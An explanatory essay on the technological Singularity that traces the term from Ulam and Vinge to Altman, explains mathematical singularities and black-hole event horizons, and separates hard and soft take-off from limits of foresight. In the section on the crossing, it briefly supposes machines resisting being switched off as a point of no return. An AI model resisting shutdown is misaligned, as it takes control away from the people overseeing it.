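# The technological Singularity as an event horizon, and "hard" versus "soft" take-off

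## Singularities, event horizons and self-improving machines

The technological Singularity is a supposed transition after which greater-than-human intelligence drives events. Most writers expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI), though the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), also counted computer networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology as possible routes. Some authors define the Singularity as the arrival of superhuman minds, and some as a runaway in the pace of progress. Others define it as a limit on forecasting, a date after which the world will be so different that nobody living earlier can usefully describe it. The word comes from mathematics and from the physics of black holes. Later writers have kept Vinge's comparison with a black hole, often describing an "event horizon"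 that hides the future. The terms "hard" and "soft" take-off describe how quickly self-improving machines would pass from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

Discussions of the technological Singularity borrow three ideas that are easy to confuse: a singular point in mathematics, the singularity inside a black hole, and the event horizon around it. The differences between them affect what conclusions the comparison can support.

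### Singular points in mathematics

The usual first example of a singularity is the function 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. As x shrinks towards zero from above, the value grows without limit. As x approaches zero from below, the value falls without limit, so that x = −0.001 gives −1,000. At zero the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined, and mathematicians say that 1/x has a singularity there. If x is the time left before some date, 1/x describes a quantity that grows without limit as the date approaches, which is called a finite-time singularity.

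A singular point need not involve anything infinite. MathWorld's *Singularity* defines the general sense as a point where an equation or a surface "blows up or becomes degenerate", and degeneracy can occur where every value is finite. The graph of the absolute value |x|, for example, is a V. The function equals 0 at zero, but its slope is −1 everywhere to the left and +1 everywhere to the right, so the corner has no single slope. Weisstein's *Singular Point* gives the curve x³ − y² = 0, which comes to a sharp tip, or cusp, where x and y are both zero. One normally finds the direction of such a curve from the rates at which the left-hand side changes with x and with y, here 3x² and −2y. Both rates are zero at the cusp, so this method gives no direction. Every number in both examples is finite. In the broad sense, a singularity is a place where some regularity that holds all around it fails,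 and anyone who uses the word needs to say which regularity they mean.

Another definition comes closer to the idea of forecasting. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Singular point* treats a singular point of an analytic function (roughly, one that a power series can represent near each ordinary point) as an obstacle to extending the function from the region where one already has it. Suppose someone knows 1/x only in the neighbourhood of x = 1. From that local knowledge they can write the series

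1 − (x − 1) + (x − 1)² − (x − 1)³ + …

and adding up its terms gives the right answer anywhere strictly between 0 and 2. At zero the sum no longer settles on a value, and it does no better at x = −1, where the terms run 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on. Yet 1/x is perfectly ordinary at −1: its value there is −1. The obstacle blocks one way of extending a description. It does not mean that nothing lies on the other side, and mathematicians can in fact reach the negative numbers from x = 1 by taking a path around zero through the complex numbers.

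### The two parts of a black hole

A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape. The event horizon is its boundary, and the gravitational singularity lies inside.

A piece of Newtonian reasoning gives the size of the horizon. The escape velocity of a body is the speed at which an object must leave its surface to get away for good without any further push. For a mass M and a distance r from its centre, that speed is √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. Squeeze the same mass into a smaller ball and r falls, so the escape velocity rises. Set it equal to the speed of light, c, and solve for r:

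r = 2GM/c²

This is the Schwarzschild radius, named after the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild. In 1916 he published the exact solution of the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, for the gravity outside a non-rotating, spherical mass. The resulting formula is the same as the Newtonian one. For the Sun's mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg, it gives a radius of about 2.95 km, compared with the Sun's actual radius of about 700,000 km. For the Earth, it gives about 9 millimetres. The radius is proportional to mass, so a black hole of 4.3 million Suns, like the one at the centre of the Milky Way, should have a horizon about 12.7 million km from its centre. NASA's *Beyond the Brink*, which documents a computer simulation of a fall into such a black hole, gives 12.5 million km.

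The two theories agree only on the formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains, a rocket could still escape a Newtonian dark star by keeping its engines running. In relativity the rocket can't escape, because nothing can travel faster than light. Nor can any force stop the body from collapsing once it has shrunk inside its Schwarzschild radius.

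What happens at the horizon depends on the observer. If a woman falling towards the hole flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch, someone at a safe distance receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals, because light that starts nearer the horizon takes longer to climb out. Her watch and everything else about her appear to slow down. The flash she sends while crossing never arrives, so the distant observer never sees her cross. She seems to freeze just above the horizon, but her image soon becomes too faint to detect because gravity also stretches the light to redder wavelengths. Time itself also passes more slowly near the horizon than far away. In the simulation by the NASA astrophysicist Jeremy Schnittman, an astronaut who flew close to the horizon and returned after six hours would be 36 minutes younger than colleagues who had waited far away.

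The falling woman notices nothing at the crossing. Her watch keeps its normal time, and no mark or barrier shows her where she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, stating that no set of local measurements could locate the horizon even in principle. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which light never escapes, so its location depends on the whole future of the spacetime around it, and its position now depends partly on what falls in later.

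A black hole's size affects when a person falling in would be torn apart. Around a black hole of up to about 30 solar masses, gravity is so much stronger at her feet than at her head that the difference can tear her apart before she reaches the horizon. At 4.3 million solar masses, she would cross the horizon intact, and the same stretching would destroy her 12.8 seconds later, according to Schnittman.

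Physicists argued for decades over whether the horizon was a singularity. Schwarzschild's solution contains terms that become infinite at r = 0 and at the horizon, r = 2GM/c². The infinity at the horizon turned out to come from the choice of coordinates, much as a traveller's longitude jumps by 180 degrees when she walks straight over the North Pole, though the ice there is ordinary. Other coordinates remove the infinity at the horizon, but none remove the one at r = 0.

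That trouble is the gravitational singularity, where general relativity no longer yields predictions. Calling it a place is a simplification. Several physicists have tried to define singularities as points missing from spacetime, but no version has won general acceptance. Under the more widely accepted definition, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that ends after a finite length (in a technical sense of length) and that could not be extended by enlarging the spacetime. For the woman inside the hole, this means that her watch reaches a certain reading and the equations have no solution for a later one. In an ordinary black hole, the stretching force also grows without limit along the way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no known kind of runaway curvature is either necessary or sufficient for such paths, so in physics, as with the cusp, a singularity and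 an infinite quantity need not occur together.

Many physicists take the singularity as a sign that general relativity no longer applies there. Newton's formula for the gravitational potential of a point mass, which varies as 1/r, also goes to infinity at zero distance, and nobody concludes that this happens in nature. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* mentions that general relativity is probably incomplete because it omits quantum effects. Other physicists accept singularities as a surprising but consistent feature of the world.

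A black hole therefore involves two different kinds of limit. General relativity still works at the horizon, but people outside receive no signal from within, although someone who fell in could observe the interior for a while. At the gravitational singularity the theory itself fails, so getting closer would not help. Stephen Hawking was writing about the singularity, not the horizon, when he said that the laws of science and the power to predict would break down, a line Brand (1999) quotes in *The Singularity*.

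### Machines that build better machines

On the AI side, the first term is superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which the system must excel. A program that beat every human at chess or at proving theorems, but could do nothing else, would therefore not qualify. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious.

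Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Writers differ in how strictly they use the phrase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this has not yet happened. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) uses it the same way, for models that each build the next without human involvement. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the phrase much more loosely, for AI that only speeds up AI research.

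A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may thus be true in the weaker sense but not in the strict one. In the weaker sense, it was already under way by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that its staff first wrote all the code themselves, then used chatbots that supplied snippets, then agents that edited whole files, and then agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. People still chose most of the goals. Self-improvement in the strict sense was still a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

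An intelligence explosion happens if the self-improvement loop runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

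The word "unquestionably" is too strong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a first machine needs twelve months to design its successor, which is a better designer and needs only six months to design the third machine, which needs three to design the fourth. Each round is shorter than the last, and ability grows explosively. But each machine may also face a harder job than the one before it, because the easy improvements have already been made. If the added difficulty outweighs the added skill, the rounds might take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven, and the machines would keep improving themselves without an explosion. Much therefore depends on the generation time, which is how long each round takes, and on how large an improvement each round brings. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a runaway case in which a "seed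 AI" makes a smarter version of itself, each cycle is faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. In the same piece, he allowed that the transition might be more gradual, with no single machine far ahead of the rest.

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, however long it lasts. A hard take-off is very short and comes with little or no warning, while a soft one takes years or longer. A take-off does not have to be an intelligence explosion, because steady work by human researchers could in principle produce the same transition.

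Whether people living before the transition can foresee what follows it is a separate question from how fast it would happen, but the literature often answers the two together. Vinge wrote both of a change that might come in the blink of an eye and of a great unknown beyond it, and a reader can easily take these for a single claim. Good separates them more clearly. He remarked that ultraintelligent designers would build later machines on principles he could not guess, which would be true even if the machines took a century to arrive. Bostrom's weeks or hours are an estimate of duration and don't indicate what a superintelligence would go on to do. A transition could take forty years and still end somewhere that nobody at its start could have described, while one that took a weekend might have quite a predictable outcome if its builders knew the first machine's goal.

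## How a word from mathematics and physics came to name a moment in technology

Histories of the technological Singularity usually begin with an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and a founder of game theory and of modern computing, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanisław Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it at the request of the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these trends made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

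Later accounts rest on that one sentence. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear who used the word. In the sentence before, he put von Neumann's remark about the danger that people might lose interest in science in quotation marks. He put none around "essential singularity", so the phrase may be his own summary. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a first draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on 30 December 1957, with a warning that he had written it in haste. That draft already contained the sentence, and Ulam did not change its wording when he revised the memoir for print. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

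"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. Near zero, 1/x grows in size without limit from every direction, but the behavior of e^(1/x) depends on the direction of approach. At x = 0.1 its value is about 22,000, and it grows without limit as x shrinks further. At x = −0.1 its value is about 0.00005, and it shrinks toward zero as x gets closer to zero. If x approaches zero through the imaginary numbers, the value circles zero at a constant distance, faster and faster. Mathematicians call such a singularity essential because no single trend, not even growth to infinity, describes the function near it. If von Neumann or Ulam had this meaning in mind, the phrase better suits a future that cannot be extrapolated than one in which something becomes infinite. Both men knew the technical term, but "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and Ulam did not explain the phrase.

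A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's vast knowledge of ancient history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function, and singular points can obstruct it. Ulam did not connect this remark with the earlier one. He recorded that von Neumann's method gave mostly correct forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War and of the fighting itself. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

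### Vinge's texts, 1982 to 1993

Vernor Vinge wrote about enhanced minds years before he named what might follow them. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee that researchers raise to human intelligence by linking it to a computer. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used "singularity" in the present sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He gave the same year in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the online Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In that interview, he said he had argued on the panel that once machines matched human intelligence, people would no longer supply the creative impetus, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. His accounts agree, but both rely on his memory of the panel about twenty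 years later.

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the word at the same conference. Vinge recalled their conversation in a 2008 interview that appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death. By Vinge's account, Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and intelligible to those who took part, and that he intended to be one of them.

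The word appeared in print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words that Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a kind of singularity, as hard to penetrate as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer be able to understand the world. Vinge's comparison is with the black hole's centre, not its horizon.

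Vinge's worry was partly professional. He thought the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. An author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* turned the difficulty into a mystery. It ran in the magazine *Analog* from May to August 1986 and came out as a book the same year. As Brand summarises the plot, the characters have spent a long time in devices called "bobbles", which seal them off from the passage of time, and emerge to find everyone else gone. They piece together the last years before the disappearance, when innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, until the record stops. One character objects to calling this an extinction. He recalls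 that past projections of technological trends had looked absurd but came true, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the twentieth century and men on the Moon a little later. Extrapolation failed, he says, only after people learned to increase intelligence itself. He calls that time a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and adds that the new models are beyond the characters' intelligence. This definition doesn't depend on a comparison with black holes, because it describes the failure of a forecasting method, as in Ulam's remark about analytic continuation.

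Later writers disagree about the idea's date because it developed over several texts. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) reproduces the *Omni* page as the first use, while a column on Reactor credits the novel. The *Omni* piece came first in print, since Vinge called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his own website.

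Most later authors cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In it, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The essay does not mention black holes or horizons. Its best-known image is the "opaque wall across the future" that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel. These writers had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to an unknowable future that would arrive soon.

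The essay's one comparison from physics comes from the study of gases. Vinge had noticed that radical ideas once took decades to become commonplace and now took about eighteen months. He compared the Singularity to "the shock in a compressible flow", and thought it drew nearer as the pace of change passed a critical value. When air flows past an obstacle faster than sound, pressure waves cannot travel far enough upstream to prepare the air for the obstacle, so pressure and density jump abruptly across a very thin layer. The image suggests a sudden change that arrives without warning, but has no bearing on whether anyone could understand what follows. Vinge dropped the line from the slightly shorter version published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* later that year, and few people have repeated it.

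### Superhuman minds as the essence

In the 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and then distanced himself from it. He thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress that kept getting faster, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end to progress.

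In *Locus* in 2001, Vinge conceded more common ground with von Neumann. Both men expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general, and Vinge to the creation of something smarter than people. By 2008, Vinge was arguing that von Neumann's version depended on his own. He told Orban that if nothing smarter than humans appeared, progress too fast for people to understand would probably not happen either.

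Vinge also named a second essence of the Singularity in the 1993 essay, when he considered how it might fail to happen. Computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Machines would be very powerful, but none would awaken, and the world would miss what he called "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A superhuman mind might not lead to a runaway, since a mind somewhat better than any human might not be able to improve on itself easily. Vinge expected a superhuman mind to bring a runaway, so he had little reason to choose between them, but the essay doesn't make clear whether a superhuman mind alone would count as the Singularity.

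Vinge explained the name most fully in the slides for two talks, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) and *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). He justified it by analogy with both mathematics and physics. In the September version, he took from mathematics the idea of a place that loses some property of regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable than what came before. In April he had listed the change of rules under mathematics, so he does not seem to have kept strictly to this division. He also offered "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism" as a joke definition.

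The denial of infinity is easy to miss, and reference works still use infinity to explain the term. The 2023 entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction starts with a graph that veers off towards infinity, then moves on to the centre of a black hole, and then to technology. The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the word leads people to assume that something must become infinite, and then to dismiss the idea as physically impossible.

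### The arrival of the event horizon

It is not clear who first described the technological Singularity as an event horizon. The best early candidate is Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Introducing Vinge's article in *Whole Earth Review* in late 1993, Brand wondered whether the world was approaching "a metaphorical 'event horizon' beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". He may have put the term in quotation marks because he had heard it used this way, or only to mark it as borrowed from physics.

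By 1998 the image was common on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits. Chislenko (1998) quoted a description of the Singularity as a black hole in the Extropian view of the world, with gravity so strong that no light could fall on what lay beyond. In a September 1998 message quoted by den Otter (1998), Michael Lorrey wrote of the "event horizon of the 'singularity'", but said that people approaching it would become more intelligent and see further ahead, so they would never reach it. His horizon recedes like the one at sea, whereas a traveller can reach and cross the horizon of a black hole.

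Moravec's 1982 objection had returned as a proposal that "horizon" was the better word. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to the list on 19 September 1998, Vinge granted that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the event as a horizon, but he kept "singularity". He argued that human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, whereas this change might be as large as the gap between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He also thought that "horizon" implied a traveller who remained the same person throughout. A child could be called an enhanced embryo, and certainly includes the embryo, but the change is so large that it seems odd to say the embryo has moved on to better things.

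The following year Brand told readers that the metaphor "comes from astrophysics", explained the horizon and the singularity at the centre, and credited Vinge with applying it to human events. This account fits the *Omni* piece but leaves out Ulam and the mathematics. In June 2004 the novelist Bruce Sterling gave a talk called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole" (Brand, 2004, *Bruce Sterling*). Vinge eventually accepted the phrase. When Orban put the "event horizon interpretation" to him in 2008, he replied that he was probably more strongly on its side than most people, and added that the point might be moot, because if the transition took years, people might become smarter along the way.

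### One word, several claims

The word's meaning had begun to change well before then. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the writer Marc Stiegler, who explained the idea in *Analog* in 1989 as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. Stiegler credited Vinge, but his definition leaves out superhuman intelligence and is much closer to Ulam's sentence.

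In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) tried to define the concept more precisely. He invited comments from scientists, philosophers and writers, and two weeks of open debate on the Extropian list followed. Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and its existence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson was disappointed and complained, in a message quoted by Lorrey (1998), that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge's summary is much weaker than the opaque wall, because it gives no speed and "less understandable" is a matter of degree.

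Nick Bostrom's contribution was more useful because he separated three claims that people had been making with one word. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that greater-than-human intelligence will come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that people can foresee almost nothing beyond some date. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means that such knowledge is impossible to obtain. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other. He thought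 it unfortunate that some had included unpredictability in the definition.

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar division into three schools, each with a modest claim and a bold one. The school of accelerating change holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its bold claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict when particular technologies will arrive. The event-horizon school, where Yudkowsky placed Vinge, holds that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Its bold claim is that nobody can predict what such minds will do without being equally intelligent. The intelligence-explosion school, which descends from I. J. Good, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its bold claim is that the loop will keep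 strengthening until it produces superintelligence. Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims support one another while the bold ones conflict. His label for Vinge's school also helped to associate Vinge with the event horizon, an image that appears in neither the *Omni* passage nor the NASA essay.

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. He regarded three as the major ones: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These correspond closely to the groupings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation, such as the merging of humanity into a larger whole, and a crisis that follows when a society becomes too interconnected to be stable. Another meaning is that the rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time, which Sandberg said few people, if any, think plausible. A nearly opposite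 meaning is that technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the inflexion point in the middle, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down. Sandberg listed Vinge under the prediction horizon, though he noted that the 1993 essay mixes several meanings.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the word, with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he used it chiefly to mean accelerating change. He expected a period of extremely rapid technological change that would transform human life around 2045. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's account of the law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that help create the next, so progress is exponential. As a process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking the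 transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but another replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so his growth curves cover both.

The table has a column for each of Bostrom's three claims and shows which ones each author requires for the word "singularity" to apply, rather than everything the author expects to happen. Good did not call his intelligence explosion a singularity, but later writers did.

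| Author | Extremely fast change | Greater-than-human intelligence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Required | Not mentioned | Not stated; human affairs cannot continue as we know them |
| Stiegler, 1989 | Required | Not mentioned | Not required; people cannot keep up |
| Vinge, in the 1983 *Omni* piece | Not stated | Required | Required |
| Vinge, in the 1993 essay | Expected; in one passage the runaway is the "essence" | Required; elsewhere this is the "essence" | Required, in that existing models fail |
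| Vinge, in his 1998 summary | Not required | Required | Weakened to "less understandable" |
| Good and Yudkowsky | Required, through self-improvement | Required | Not required |
| Kurzweil | Required | Expected as part of the change | Not required |

Kurzweil and Vinge differ most in the last column. Kurzweil's method depends on extrapolation, which Vinge says fails at the Singularity. A forecaster can combine their approaches by using the curves to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive and predicting nothing beyond that date. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil also described the decades after his predicted date.

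## How well the black hole fits

Vinge first compared the Singularity with the centre of a black hole, but later writers more often compare it with the edge, or event horizon. A complete comparison needs a technological counterpart for the centre, where the laws of physics fail; the horizon, which lets no information out; the crossing, which nobody can reverse; and the observer, who may be far away or falling in.

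### The centre

General relativity breaks down at the gravitational singularity, and its own equations lead there. A physicist can apply them step by step to a collapsing star until they give no further results.

No theory of technology breaks down in this way. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and could not send signals faster than light. Looser regularities might fail, such as the growth rate of an economy, the time a new product takes to spread, or the assumption that people make the important decisions. Vinge's claim that we would have to discard existing models is a judgement about such regularities, and nobody has derived it from the models.

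Melting ice is a closer match. Brian Hurt suggested the term "technological phase change" in a comment on Brad Templeton's 2004 blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. Hurt wrote that ice follows predictable rules until it melts, but that nobody can extrapolate from them to the rules for water. Melting also takes time, and part of the ice can stay solid after the rest has melted. The comparison includes a change of rules but doesn't imply that there are no rules afterwards. It is also less discouraging than a black hole, because someone who understands water molecules can explain both ice and water.

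### The horizon

An event horizon hides the inside of a black hole from everyone outside, but light still falls in, so a traveller who has crossed it can go on watching the stars outside. Time is one-sided in a similar way, since people in 2100 will be able to read today's newspapers but nobody today can read theirs.

No signals reach us from any future date, however, and people still forecast the coming week quite well because their models continue to apply. Physicists likewise have never received a signal from inside a black hole, yet Schnittman could calculate how long a traveller would survive there. A horizon prevents observation, but physicists can still predict what happens beyond it, except at the centre.

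The event horizon is therefore the wrong part of the black hole to stand for a point beyond which nobody can predict what comes next. The short blog post *The event horizon is near* uses it this way when it suggests that "event horizon" would be a better name for Kurzweil's singularity. It describes the horizon as a surface beyond which one can never know anything, which is too strong. It also says that gravity rips apart anyone who comes near, which is true only of smaller black holes. Vinge originally chose the centre, which fits his meaning better.

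### The observer

A distant observer can stay outside a black hole forever, but anyone who lives long enough will reach the year 2040. People who live through a technological transition are therefore more like someone falling into a black hole than someone watching from far away. Moravec's objection to Vinge in 1982 rested on the same point.

Bostrom has used the falling traveller to explain why people might not know when they had crossed the horizon. In remarks to Business Insider quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he described someone who glides over it and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while "everything still seems the same as before". This is accurate for a large black hole. By the same analogy, an uneventful present is not evidence for or against our having crossed.

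Brand thought that people might end up on different sides of the horizon. Some would keep up with each new technology and cross out of sight, while others would lag behind, feeling the pull of a change they could no longer see. He also compared the strain of rapid change to a falling traveller being stretched "like taffy", because some parts of us resist the pull more than others. In a very large black hole, the stretching becomes lethal only after the traveller has crossed the horizon, so feeling little strain at the crossing doesn't mean the traveller is safe.

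The comparison also has trouble because a limit of foresight can move as time passes, while a black hole's horizon, for a distant observer, stays in place as long as nothing more falls in. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 can see thirty years ahead, to 2030. If she can still see thirty years ahead in 2010, the limit has moved to 2040, and she will never reach it while her foresight stays the same. For the limit to stay at 2030, her foresight must shrink by a full year every year, to twenty years in 2010 and to nothing in 2030. If it shrinks by half a year every year, she will be able to see to 2045 when she gets to 2030, and she will reach the limit in 2060.

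Vinge's opaque wall requires foresight to end at a fixed point in time. If foresight only has a limited range, the result is more like Lorrey's horizon, which recedes as we advance. A forecaster who can't see past 2030 can't tell from that alone whether she will see further as 2030 approaches.

In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 debate, Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implied an observer, allowed for many points of entry, and had a position that always eluded people. He thought most people were already unable to predict how civilisation would develop, because they had no relevant model of it. His term describes a limit of foresight more accurately than "event horizon" does, but it means that people reach the limit at different times, so there is no single answer to whether humanity has crossed it.

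### The crossing

Once a traveller is inside an ordinary, non-rotating black hole, every path leads to the centre. Nothing in technology makes it so completely impossible to turn back, but people might still lose the ability in practice, for example if machines resisted being switched off or rival states could not agree to stop.

A point of no return in this sense is a reasonable idea, but it concerns control, while Vinge's wall concerns foresight. "Event horizon" suggests a loss of both, but evidence for one loss is not evidence for the other. People might foresee an outcome they can't prevent, or still be able to stop a process whose outcome they can't guess.

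A point of no return can also be impossible to detect at the time. If a woman were floating at the centre of a huge, collapsing hollow shell with the mass of 4.3 million Suns, her instruments would detect no gravity from it, because the pulls from its different parts cancel out. The shell will become a black hole when it shrinks to its Schwarzschild radius of 12.7 million km, a distance light takes about 42 seconds to travel. During the last 42 seconds before the shell reaches that size, a flash from her lamp can no longer get out in time, so she is already inside an event horizon even though her instruments still detect nothing.

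If something stopped the shell before it reached that radius, no black hole would form, and she would never have been inside a horizon. Saying that she is inside one is therefore a prediction about the shell. Similarly, a person who says that humanity has passed the point of no return is predicting that nothing will stop the process, and also claiming that nothing could.

### Other names

Templeton objected to the word "Singularity" because the path through such a change is continuous. He gave the example of language, saying that human ancestors without speech could not have understood the beauty of poetry, however long someone spent explaining it, but nobody can name the second when a language fit for Shakespeare arose. He concluded that the term was wrong for readers who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else.

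Continuity alone does not rule out the word "singularity". The V-shaped graph of |x| is continuous but has a singular point at its corner, and Templeton included sharp corners in his list of the word's mathematical meanings. His argument therefore needs the stronger claim that history has no sharp corner. Yet he suggested replacing the word with "blind corner", a sharp but not impossible turn that people can't see around until they get there. He admitted that this image doesn't convey acceleration. It still improves on the black hole, because a driver can stop before a blind corner and can see the road again after it.

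The replies to his post offered several other names, each of which keeps a different feature:

- Damien Broderick proposed "the Spike", which he had already used as a book title. It conveys the acceleration but not the difficulty of seeing ahead.
- A reader called Sam suggested "tipping point", as epidemiologists use it. A trend builds up unnoticed and then changes everything very quickly, and people can usually identify the trigger only afterwards.
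- Another reader, Steve, suggested "the Emergence", though he saw little wrong with the existing word. It was well established, he wrote, and people only needed a pronounceable label that nobody else had taken.

Brian Atkins defended "Singularity" on different grounds. He thought Templeton was assuming a transition slow enough for people to follow. In a hard take-off, people might look back and identify "75.8 hours in 2018" as the time when things changed, and the word would then be close to its mathematical origins. No such change happened in 2018, but how well the name fits does depend partly on how fast the change is. Templeton later replied to Steve that there had been several singularities before, and that people who came after one might not be sure when it had happened.

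The black hole metaphor also has a more general defence. Brand wrote that an effective metaphor hides distracting elements and reveals essential ones. Calling a colleague a bulldozer, for example, doesn't require the colleague to be like one in every way. On this view, the Singularity needs to resemble an event horizon only in that people on the near side can't see what is on the far side.

This is a good answer to complaints about tidal forces, but only if the speaker makes clear which feature of the black hole they mean. Otherwise listeners will assume other features apply too, and "we have passed the event horizon" will sound as if someone has discovered that nobody can turn back, even if the speaker has no evidence of that.

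### Claims to have crossed

The best-known claim to have crossed the horizon comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who began *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not say what the horizon was, so the claim can be tested only by trying different meanings of the term.

Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. If this means only that AI helps people do AI research faster, researchers could easily test it by comparing similar teams with and without AI tools. Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting two or three times their former productivity, but this is weak evidence because people can misjudge their own speed. If the horizon is instead the point at which AI improves itself without human help, then by Altman's own account humanity had not passed it.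 He called the existing use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code autonomously.

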